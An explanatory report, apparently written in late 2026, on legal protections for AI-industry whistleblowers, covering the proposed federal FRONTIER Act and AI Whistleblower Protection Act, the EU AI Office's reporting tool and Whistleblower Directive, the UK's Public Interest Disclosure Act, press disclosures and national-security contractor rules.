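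The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither measure is a statute, and neither has overridden the protections in section 1102.5 or SB 53.

The most important proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents. It would not affect generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so Section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois should survive.

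SB 53's ban on retaliation is less certain to survive because it targets AI developers. The federal bill doesn't mention whistleblowers, and a ban on punishing employees is not obviously a rule about disclosures, audits or incident reports by the company. An employee would therefore have a good argument that the ban remained in force. A company could reply that the ban exists to enforce California's transparency rules and should lose force with them.

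Those transparency rules are at much greater risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office has said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it did, an employee could no longer report a breach of SB 53's framework duty as a violation of state law. But the FRONTIER Act would create its own duty to publish a framework and comply with it, and an employee in California could report a breach of that duty instead, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal statutes.

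The federal bill would be an incomplete replacement for SB 53. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill would forbid them only in certain documents it requires, such as the report a developer must publish about each new model. If an executive's speech misled customers about a biological risk, an employee might have to rely on consumer-protection law.

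The bill would give developers at least a year after it became law to publish their federal frameworks, but it sets no such delay for preemption. In the meantime, a company might have no enforceable framework, so its staff would have no breach of one to report.

The sponsors are rewriting this part of the bill. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That version would probably save SB 53's wider ban on misleading statements. It would also create a new dispute about which law is more protective, for example when a state law covers more statements but the federal law requires faster reports. The sponsors had not published the full text by the end of November.

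An earlier draft, proposed in June, combined protections for AI whistleblowers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan, who proposed it, later split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause but no whistleblower section, so passing it alone would weaken some state rules without adding a federal protection for employees.

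Technology companies argue that they need one set of national rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who leads an industry group, said that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for rules against retaliation, because a company can comply with all of them by not punishing anyone who reports a danger to the authorities. Employees would also benefit from a national rule, provided it was at least as strong as New York's, because their protection would no longer depend on where they worked.

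Some states are still trying to add protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This makes a bill that simply erases state protections less likely to pass. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

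## What would the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

An AI company employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may currently be protected in one state but not in another. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would create a single federal rule forbidding employers to retaliate against people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

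### What workers could report

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. An engineer could report that any employee's laptop can download a new model's weights, even if nobody had stolen them and no law required the company to restrict access. The AI must be at or above the level "generally considered state-of-the-art" at the time of the lapse, so a report about an older model might not qualify.

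An AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The law doesn't have to mention AI, so breaking federal privacy law while collecting training data would qualify. An AI violation can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list the ways the harm must come about.

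The worker must reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. The bill's wording is stricter than the good-faith standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The definitions would apply to some typical reports as follows:

| Report | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves could easily copy the company's newest model | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
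| Thieves could easily copy a model well behind the state of the art | Uncertain |
| The company lied to investors about a failed safety test | Yes, as a suspected breach of federal law |
| The company ignored a test showing that its model helps people make biological weapons | Yes, as a failure to respond to a danger |
| The company broke a promise in its SB 53 framework, with no specific danger | Probably not, unless it also broke federal law |

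### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect a sales engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, whereas California law probably does not. It would not protect an unpaid researcher whom the company invited to probe its model, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the person's work.

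Workers could report to:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law-enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor
- anyone else at the employer who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or address the misconduct

The bill also protects people who testify or help in an investigation by Congress or an agency. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

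The bill would less clearly protect reports to state officials. In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" normally means the head of the US Justice Department. A state attorney general's office might count as a law-enforcement agency, but in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add state officials expressly. Until Congress did so, the engineer would be safer writing to a federal agency than to California's Attorney General.

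### From a complaint to a remedy

If the engineer wrote to a member of Congress and her company fired her, she would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Labor Department would follow the procedure and burden of proof in an existing whistleblower law for aviation workers. If it had not issued a final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury.

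The bill's time limits for going to court are generous, but they don't apply to the first complaint to the department, for which the aviation law allows only 90 days. A worker who misses that deadline could also lose the right to sue, because the bill requires her to complain to the department first.

Under the Act, a worker could not sue more than six years after the retaliation, more than three years after she knew or should have known the important facts, or in any case more than ten years after the retaliation. Gitau and colleagues think the later of the six-year and three-year deadlines would apply. On that reading, a worker who discovered after five years that her old employer had blacklisted her would have three more years to sue.

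The wording could also mean that a claim must meet both limits. Someone who knew immediately why she lost her job would then have only three years to sue. But under that reading no one could sue after six years, so the ten-year limit would have no purpose. A court might therefore prefer the reading that allows more time, though a cautious lawyer would sue within three years.

If the engineer won, the company would have to:

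- give her back her job with the seniority she would have had
- pay double the wages she had lost, with interest
- compensate her for other losses, including her legal costs

No contract could waive the bill's rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief under it. The ban on waivers protects only the rights the bill creates. It would have stopped OpenAI from using an exit agreement to bar Daniel Kokotajlo from reporting an AI violation to Congress. It would not clearly have saved his equity, because he expected to lose it for refusing to sign, not for making a report. Nor would it have stopped Meta from taking Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration over a book, since the bill doesn't protect public criticism.

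### If the company makes a token response

Suppose a test shows that a model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. An engineer tells her managers, who hold one meeting, add a line to the terms of use forbidding such requests, and release the model. She reports this to a Senate committee. The company fires her, then argues that she had no AI violation to report because it had responded to the danger.

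Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, partly because of cases like this. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and courts could take years to do so. In the meantime, an employer could use even a cosmetic measure as a defence.

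They would keep the phrase "substantial and specific danger". It comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and courts have been interpreting it for three decades.

The engineer would still have a good argument against her company, because a line in the terms of use does almost nothing to stop a terrorist and is hard to call an appropriate response. She also wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that she reasonably believed it was. Her case would be harder if the company had added a filter that blocked most dangerous requests. Her belief should still qualify if experts could reasonably disagree about whether the filter was enough, but she might have to sue to establish that.

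The best argument for the wording is that every powerful model poses some danger, and companies pay people to find it. The wording distinguishes an ordinary test result from an accusation that managers mishandled one. It also gives managers a reason to act quickly and record what they did. But deleting the words would do little harm to a responsible employer, because a company that has fixed a problem has no good reason to punish the person who found it.

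The wording causes a more serious problem for early warnings. If the engineer told her supervisor about the result an hour after the test and he fired her that afternoon, the company would not yet have failed to respond to anything when she spoke. She could argue that firing her was the failure, but it came after her report. A court might try to protect her anyway, since the bill expressly covers reports to supervisors. Deleting the words would remove the problem.

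### The other gaps that AIWI identified

The July 2026 analysis supports the bill but recommends amendments, including one to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current text, an employee who reports only that her company broke its SB 53 framework has not reported a breach of federal law. In California she could rely on section 1102.5 instead, so the gap matters more to colleagues in states with weaker protection. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its federal framework duty would narrow the gap.

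#### Outside evaluators

AI companies let outside organisations test their models before release, often through partnerships that involve no payment. Gitau and colleagues point out that the testers may see a company publish only its favourable results, or design a test in a way that understates what the model can do.

The bill would stop a testing organisation from firing an employee who reported this, but it would not stop the AI company from retaliating, because the AI company doesn't pay her and so isn't her employer. The AI company could have her removed from the project or cut off her organisation's access to its models. Her managers might therefore discourage her from reporting, since the organisation may be unable to do its work without that access.

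The proposed amendment would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The ban on retaliation would also apply to any organisation that can influence that person's work under a written contract. They could go directly to court if a complaint to the Labor Department didn't suit their situation.

Grassley dealt with a similar problem after he and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They complained that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. Of the first 1,600 cases, more than 1,000 had been dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

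Even with the amendment, an AI company could choose a different tester when an agreement ended. The first tester would struggle to prove that her report was the reason.

#### Equity

The bill would award whistleblowers double their lost pay but doesn't mention equity, which is a large part of compensation at AI companies. According to self-reported figures in the analysis, the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity.

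If half of that engineer's pay were equity and she spent a year out of work, she would lose about $278,500 in salary and the same amount in equity. Doubling only the salary would give her $557,000, which only replaces what she lost. If back pay included equity, doubling it would give her about $1.1 million. The difference could be much larger for a senior employee with several years of unvested shares that were rising in value.

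A court might compensate a whistleblower for lost equity under the bill's other remedies. But Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and that one court recently held that stock options aren't wages. They propose adding equity to the definition of back pay so that employees would not have to take that risk.

#### Visas

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If the company fires a researcher for whistleblowing, she may also lose the right to stay in the country. She could have to leave long before the Labor Department's 180 days ended, and a later order to rehire her would not by itself restore her visa.

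Under the proposed amendment, withdrawing or refusing to renew a worker's sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case that this had put her immigration status at risk would receive permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The proposal follows the POWER Act, an earlier bill that Congress has not enacted.

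#### Discouraging reports in advance

The ban on waivers mainly helps employees who already know that an NDA can't block a protected report, because others may believe the NDA and stay silent. A company could keep a misleading clause in its contracts and risk only that a court would refuse to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to discourage reports at all, as SEC Rule 21F-17 already does for reports about securities.

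The bill would ban retaliation but contains no fines, and a ban works better if breaking it is expensive. The analysis suggests fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. It also suggests prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate, but it predicts few prosecutions, so the fines seem more likely to change company policy.

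Two smaller amendments would protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, and people who help a colleague make a report. If the sales engineer gave the risk evaluator evidence for her letter to Congress, the current text might protect her but not him, unless he was also assisting an official investigation.

### What employers could object to

The bill's breadth would probably worry employers outside the AI industry most. It defines AI to include systems that learn from data and improve, and techniques such as machine learning that approximate a cognitive task. It sets no minimum size for the employer or the model, so it could cover a bank that uses machine learning to detect fraud or a hospital that uses it to read scans. The bill excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but employers and workers could disagree about where that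 exclusion ends.

Senator Rand Paul raised a similar concern about a different AI bill in September 2026. He objected to requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced AI because the rule might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The concern is weaker for a whistleblower law because a hospital would only have to refrain from punishing staff who reported a serious danger, not redesign its software.

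The bill has no exception for trade secrets, and companies could object that a worker could send technical details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. But it protects only a "lawful act", which gives companies an argument against a worker who discloses more than she should. The bill also doesn't extend the federal trade-secret immunity, which covers reports of suspected legal violations, to reports of lawful dangers, because it doesn't make it illegal to respond badly to one.

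The bill gives regulators no new power to stop a dangerous release. Congress could hold a hearing, but an agency would need authority under another law to intervene.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, supports the House version, H.R.3460. The bill's backers include the Government Accountability Project, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

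The US Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed six cosponsors and no further Senate action as of June 2026.

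In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote. Any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explained about another bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported Grassley's attempt without naming an objector and described the bill as pending on 5 November. In October, the National Whistleblower Center was still asking supporters to press their representatives to pass the bill.

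Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. It could pass as part of the AI package whose June draft protected whistleblowers. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he might recombine the package's parts into one bill for a House vote in December. The Senate would also have to pass that bill within weeks.

Democrats will control the committees in the new Congress and, by Lau and colleagues' count, hold 56 Senate seats. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a new version of the bill would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

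## What do EU and UK law protect?

An engineer in Dublin or London can already rely on a national whistleblower law, while the US Congress is still debating a federal one for AI. EU law protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. UK law also protects people who report a danger that breaks no law.

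### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, launched an online reporting tool for insiders. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called it the world's first channel to specialise in AI. AIWI had advised the Office on the tool's policies.

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The report must also concern something within the Office's remit, which the July 2026 text from the Council of the EU (2026) redefined for AI systems. The remit now covers:

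- general-purpose AI models, such as the ones that power chatbots
- AI systems built on such a model, if the same company or group developed both
- AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Facebook or Google Search

ChatGPT falls within the AI Office's remit because OpenAI developed both the chatbot and its models. If another company builds recruitment software on an OpenAI model, that company's staff would have to report a breach to a national authority instead. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise fall to the AI Office, including those used in critical infrastructure and by border agencies.

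The breaches can involve prohibited uses of AI, transparency, high-risk systems or the rules for general-purpose models, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank. The European Commission also invites reports of "harmful practices", so the Office may read a report that doesn't identify a breach, but the law may not protect the person who sent it.

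A report works like this:

1. The insider describes the problem in any official EU language and attaches any documents. She doesn't have to give her name.
2. She gets access to a secure inbox, where the Office can ask her questions without learning who she is.
3. The Office confirms within seven working days that it has received the report.
4. Within 14 working days, it tells her whether the matter falls within its remit. If not, it can direct her to a national channel.
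5. It tells her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the insider's consent before giving a third party anything that identifies her. AIWI thought these rules looked strong as written but could not check how the Office applied them.

### Complaints from people outside the company

Anyone else can use the AI Act Complaint Tool, but the European Commission requires a name and contact details. A third route, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), is for companies that build products on another company's model. The three compare as follows:

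| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream providers' channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People professionally connected to the company | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model |
| What it covers | Models and AI systems within the AI Office's remit | AI systems within the AI Office's remit | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models |
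| Anonymous? | Yes | No | No |
| What it turns away | People with no professional connection; matters outside the remit | Breaches of other EU or national laws; breaches of the rules for general-purpose models | Complaints about AI systems |

These rules leave out some people who may know a lot. Suppose a university researcher with no link to an AI company discovers that its general-purpose model helps people carry out cyberattacks. She isn't an insider or a downstream provider, and the complaint tool doesn't accept allegations about general-purpose models. She could still write to the AI Office, but none of the three procedures would apply to her letter.

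The Commission keeps downstream providers' files for ten years after closing a case, and the accused company can get access to them to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small company may therefore hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

### When legal protection began

The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act hides an insider's identity, but it can't stop her employer from firing her if the employer works out who she is. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported at the launch that the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive would not protect people who reported breaches of the Act from retaliation until 2 August 2026.

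AIWI argued that the directive already applied, because it covers product safety and the AI Act is a product-safety law. That argument could still matter to someone who reported a breach in early 2026 and lost her job for it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of AI Act breaches. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but kept 2 August as the general starting date. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 87.

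The Omnibus temporarily reduced what people can report by delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. If an employee finds today that her company's ranking software would fail those requirements, she has not found a current breach. But the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so she might be protected if the company clearly had no plan to comply in time.

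A directive takes effect mainly through the laws each member state passes. Germany's whistleblower law lists the rules it covers, and the German parliament added the AI Act to the list just before the EU deadline. The change took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's federal law gazette. In a country that has a similar list but hasn't updated it, an employee could argue that Article 87 protects her directly, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies without national legislation. It is a good argument, but she might have to make it in court after losing her job.

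Some national laws protect more kinds of reports than the directive requires. Ireland's law covers reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, and France's covers reports of threats to the public interest. Several American AI companies have offices in Dublin, and Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, so many AI workers in Europe can report a danger without identifying a breach of the law.

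### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, whether or not they are employees. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns an area of law the directive covers. She can report inside the company, or go straight to a public authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office.

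Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. National authorities have similar deadlines but can take six months in justified cases.

If a company fires a whistleblower, she has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had a different, justified reason. This helps someone who has no document connecting her dismissal to her report.

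The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against NDA claims also covers trade secrets, if the whistleblower reported properly and reasonably believed she had to disclose them to reveal the breach. She can't sign this protection away, and an arbitration clause she accepted before the dispute can't limit it. American trade-secret immunity is weaker because it doesn't expressly block a claim for breach of contract.

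The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, financial services, consumer protection, the environment and privacy. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is technically lawful.

This limit matters less at the companies building the most powerful models, because Article 55 of the AI Act gives them a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice to help companies comply lists four such risks, including that a model will help people carry out large cyberattacks.

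The engineer whose model failed its safety test could therefore report a failure to mitigate that risk, but in California she would struggle to show that SB 53 covers the same result.

The company could argue that it had assessed the risk and reasonably decided to accept it. The AI Act doesn't set the exact level of risk at which a release becomes unlawful, so the AI Office might agree with the company. The engineer would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to think the safeguards fell short of what Article 55 requires. If the Office agreed with her, the Commission could request under Article 93 that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's Attorney General has no clear power to do this when a release is lawful.

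### Does the directive cover staff in the United States?

An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so her information could be useful. But AIWI says the directive protects people from retaliation only if their employment contracts fall under EU law, so she can't rely on it if her employer fires her in California.

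American law may not protect her report to the AI Office either. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers violations of local, state and federal law, not EU law. SB 53 doesn't include foreign regulators in its list of people she can safely tell about a catastrophic danger. Federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so it wouldn't clearly cover a technical document she sent to Brussels.

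AIWI suggests she might qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow the SEC's own procedure. She should therefore speak to an American lawyer before she uses the tool. If she goes ahead, her main protection is that the company may never learn who she is.

Her position would be different if she normally worked in the company's Dublin office. Under EU rules on employment contracts, a clause choosing California law can't remove the mandatory protections of the country where she works. Her American nationality and her employer's American headquarters wouldn't change this. A week-long business trip to Dublin would probably not bring her under Irish law.

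### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The EU directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, which has had its own whistleblower law since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that their information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a crime
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
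- damage to the environment
- a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these

The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely to happen. The danger category has no minimum number of victims and doesn't require a breach of law. An engineer in London could therefore report a model that helps people make conventional explosives, even if its release was lawful. SB 53's list of dangers doesn't include that risk.

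The company might object that a disaster was unlikely. In a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" to mean more probable than not, and few engineers could say that about a terrorist attack. But under the Act it is enough that someone is likely to be endangered, and a small chance of a serious attack can put people in danger even if the attack never happens. No leading case has yet applied this wording to an AI model, so the engineer would be wise to explain how the model could hurt people and what evidence she has.

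The Act also covers wrongdoing abroad and breaches of foreign law. An employee in London can therefore tell her manager that her company's California office has broken SB 53 or the EU AI Act. This coverage is broader than that of California's section 1102.5, but the Act sets strict limits on who can receive the report.

A worker gets protection most easily by reporting to her employer or a legal adviser. She can also go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other official on a government list, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within that person's remit and that the information is substantially true. The list includes the data-protection regulator, the Health and Safety Executive and members of Parliament, but not the EU's AI Office. If the London engineer used the AI Office's tool, she would have to meet the same much stricter conditions for protection as if she had gone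 to the press.

The Act protects employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not volunteers or people who are genuinely self-employed. An unpaid researcher who tests a company's model would probably have no claim under the Act, while the EU directive could cover her as a volunteer. British law also doesn't require most companies to run a whistleblowing channel or answer a report by a deadline.

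An employee who loses her job for making a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from her first day at work, and compensation has no upper limit. She can also ask a tribunal to order the company to keep paying her until the case ends, but she must apply within seven days of the dismissal.

### Contract breaches and NDAs in the UK

Reporting a breach of contract can qualify for protection because a contract creates legal obligations. If an AI company promised a customer in a contract to withhold any model that failed a safety test, the engineer could report a breach of that promise. A voluntary pledge on the company's website might not create a legal obligation, but she could still report any danger that resulted.

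UK whistleblowing law once protected complaints that had little to do with the public. In *Parkins v Sodexho*, an appeal tribunal held that a worker could rely on a breach of his own employment contract, which allowed workers to present private disputes about pay or hours as whistleblowing. Parliament responded in 2013 by requiring workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest.

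The public interest test is not very demanding. Mohamed Nurmohamed, a director at an estate agency, said the agency had manipulated its accounts to reduce the commission it paid to about 100 managers, including him. In 2017, the Court of Appeal upheld a decision that he could reasonably believe his disclosure was in the public interest, even though he was mainly worried about his own pay. A report that a model endangers its users would usually pass easily.

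The Act makes any agreement, including a settlement of a legal dispute, void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A former employee who signed a non-disparagement agreement could therefore report a dangerous release to a prescribed person, but the company could still enforce the agreement if she criticised its chief executive's management style on a podcast.

The latest UK reform, the Employment Rights Act 2025, does little for AI workers because it adds no category for AI and no duty for AI companies to set up a reporting channel. Since April 2026, it has expressly listed sexual harassment as wrongdoing that workers can report. It also provides for extending the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six, but a cautious worker would still act within three.

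### When the law protects disclosure to the press

The EU and the UK both protect some people who go to a journalist, but usually only if they have first reported elsewhere. American laws for private-sector workers generally don't protect them. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper, holding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect disclosures to the media. American labour law lets many employees talk to reporters about their pay and working conditions, but that right does not by itself cover talking about a dangerous product.

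The rules compare as follows:

| | Usual first step | When she can go to the press without it | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Report to an authority and wait three to six months for appropriate action | The danger to the public may be imminent or manifest, or reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success | She reasonably believes that the information is true and that the directive covers it |
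| UK | Report to the employer or a prescribed person | She reasonably expects retaliation; no prescribed person covers the matter and she expects the employer to destroy evidence; or the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious | She believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in the circumstances |
| US private sector | None that leads to general protection | None | Narrow exceptions, such as working conditions |

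The engineer in London has already taken the first step by telling her managers about the failed test. If she then went to a newspaper, a tribunal would decide whether that was reasonable. It would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, how the company had responded and whether she had broken a duty of confidentiality to someone else. Her case would be stronger if she told the newspaper that the model failed without handing over the prompts that made it fail. She would probably lose her protection if the newspaper paid her.

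Under the directive, she would normally have to report to an authority before going public. She could try to skip this step because the model was already released and criminals could use it at any time. The company might reply that the danger was still speculative, and she wouldn't know which side a court would take until after she had spoken out.

The right to freedom of expression can protect some disclosures that whistleblowing laws do not. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements. The arrangements were lawful, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for the leak. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction covers the UK and every EU country, held that his conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The judges accepted that information about lawful conduct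 can be important enough to justify a leak. Halet won more than ten years after he gave the journalist the documents, so the ruling is more useful to a lawyer defending a source than to an employee deciding whether to leak.

The main argument for protecting press disclosures is that every other recipient can fail. Managers may profit from the release, and a regulator may be slow or have no power to stop it. Publicity can put pressure on both. Protection can also help before anything is published, because a company has more reason to take an internal report seriously if the employee can lawfully go to a newspaper later.

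Publishing a secret can't be undone. An article about a model's weaknesses could teach criminals how to exploit them, and a mistaken accusation could damage a company before it had a chance to respond. A regulator can check the same claims in private. Ganz and Koch object that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States, but that is mainly an argument about whether a law could pass.

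The European rules address much of this by making the press a last resort in most cases. They would work better for AI if they also distinguished between revealing that a danger exists and revealing how to cause it. The UK's reasonableness test lets a tribunal consider that difference, while the EU directive protects only what the reporter reasonably believed she had to disclose. Neither would protect an engineer who published a working attack method when describing the failed test would have been enough.

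## What happens when a report involves national security?

An engineer whose tests show that a model helps people build biological weapons can report this without revealing any government secret. The danger is to national security, but the test result belongs to her company, and ordinary whistleblower law applies. She faces much stricter rules if the government has classified the result.

"National security" can refer to the danger, the content of the report, the reporter's job or the government's own conduct:

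| What "national security" refers to | AI example | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | A company's own test shows that its model helps terrorists make a biological weapon | SB 53 and other laws may protect the report |
| The content | A report quotes a classified government test of the model | Only authorised people may receive it, by secure means |
| The reporter's job | An engineer working for an intelligence agency finds that her company overcharged it | She loses the usual protection for contractors' staff, even if nothing she reports is classified |
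| The government's conduct | The military lawfully uses a model to run cyberattacks without human oversight | SB 53 does not treat the risk as catastrophic |

### Why more AI staff now meet these rules

In May 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of the networks handle secret data and others are for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Staff who install or repair a model on these networks will generally need security clearances.

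Anthropic was not among the eight, but the military was already using its Claude model on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defence contractor. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted those terms removed. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An AI company therefore has a financial reason to ignore an employee who objects to such a use.

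The government is also testing models in secret. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Companies can choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms covering nondisclosure and insider risk.

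Officials may share their assessments with developers, so a company's safety staff could learn something about their own model that they are forbidden to tell most of their colleagues.

### Protection for government contractors' staff

An AI company that sells to the government is a federal contractor, which gives its staff a protection that most AI workers lack. Section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* forbids Defense Department contractors to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of:

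- gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract, or a gross waste of the department's money
- an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a contract
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

Under the text of section 4701, a report of danger doesn't have to involve a breach of law or any connection to the employer's government contract. An engineer at a Pentagon supplier could therefore argue that the section protects her report of a dangerous but lawful release, whatever state she works in. The company might reply that Congress meant only dangers connected with government work, or that its agreement with the Pentagon is not the kind of contract the section covers.

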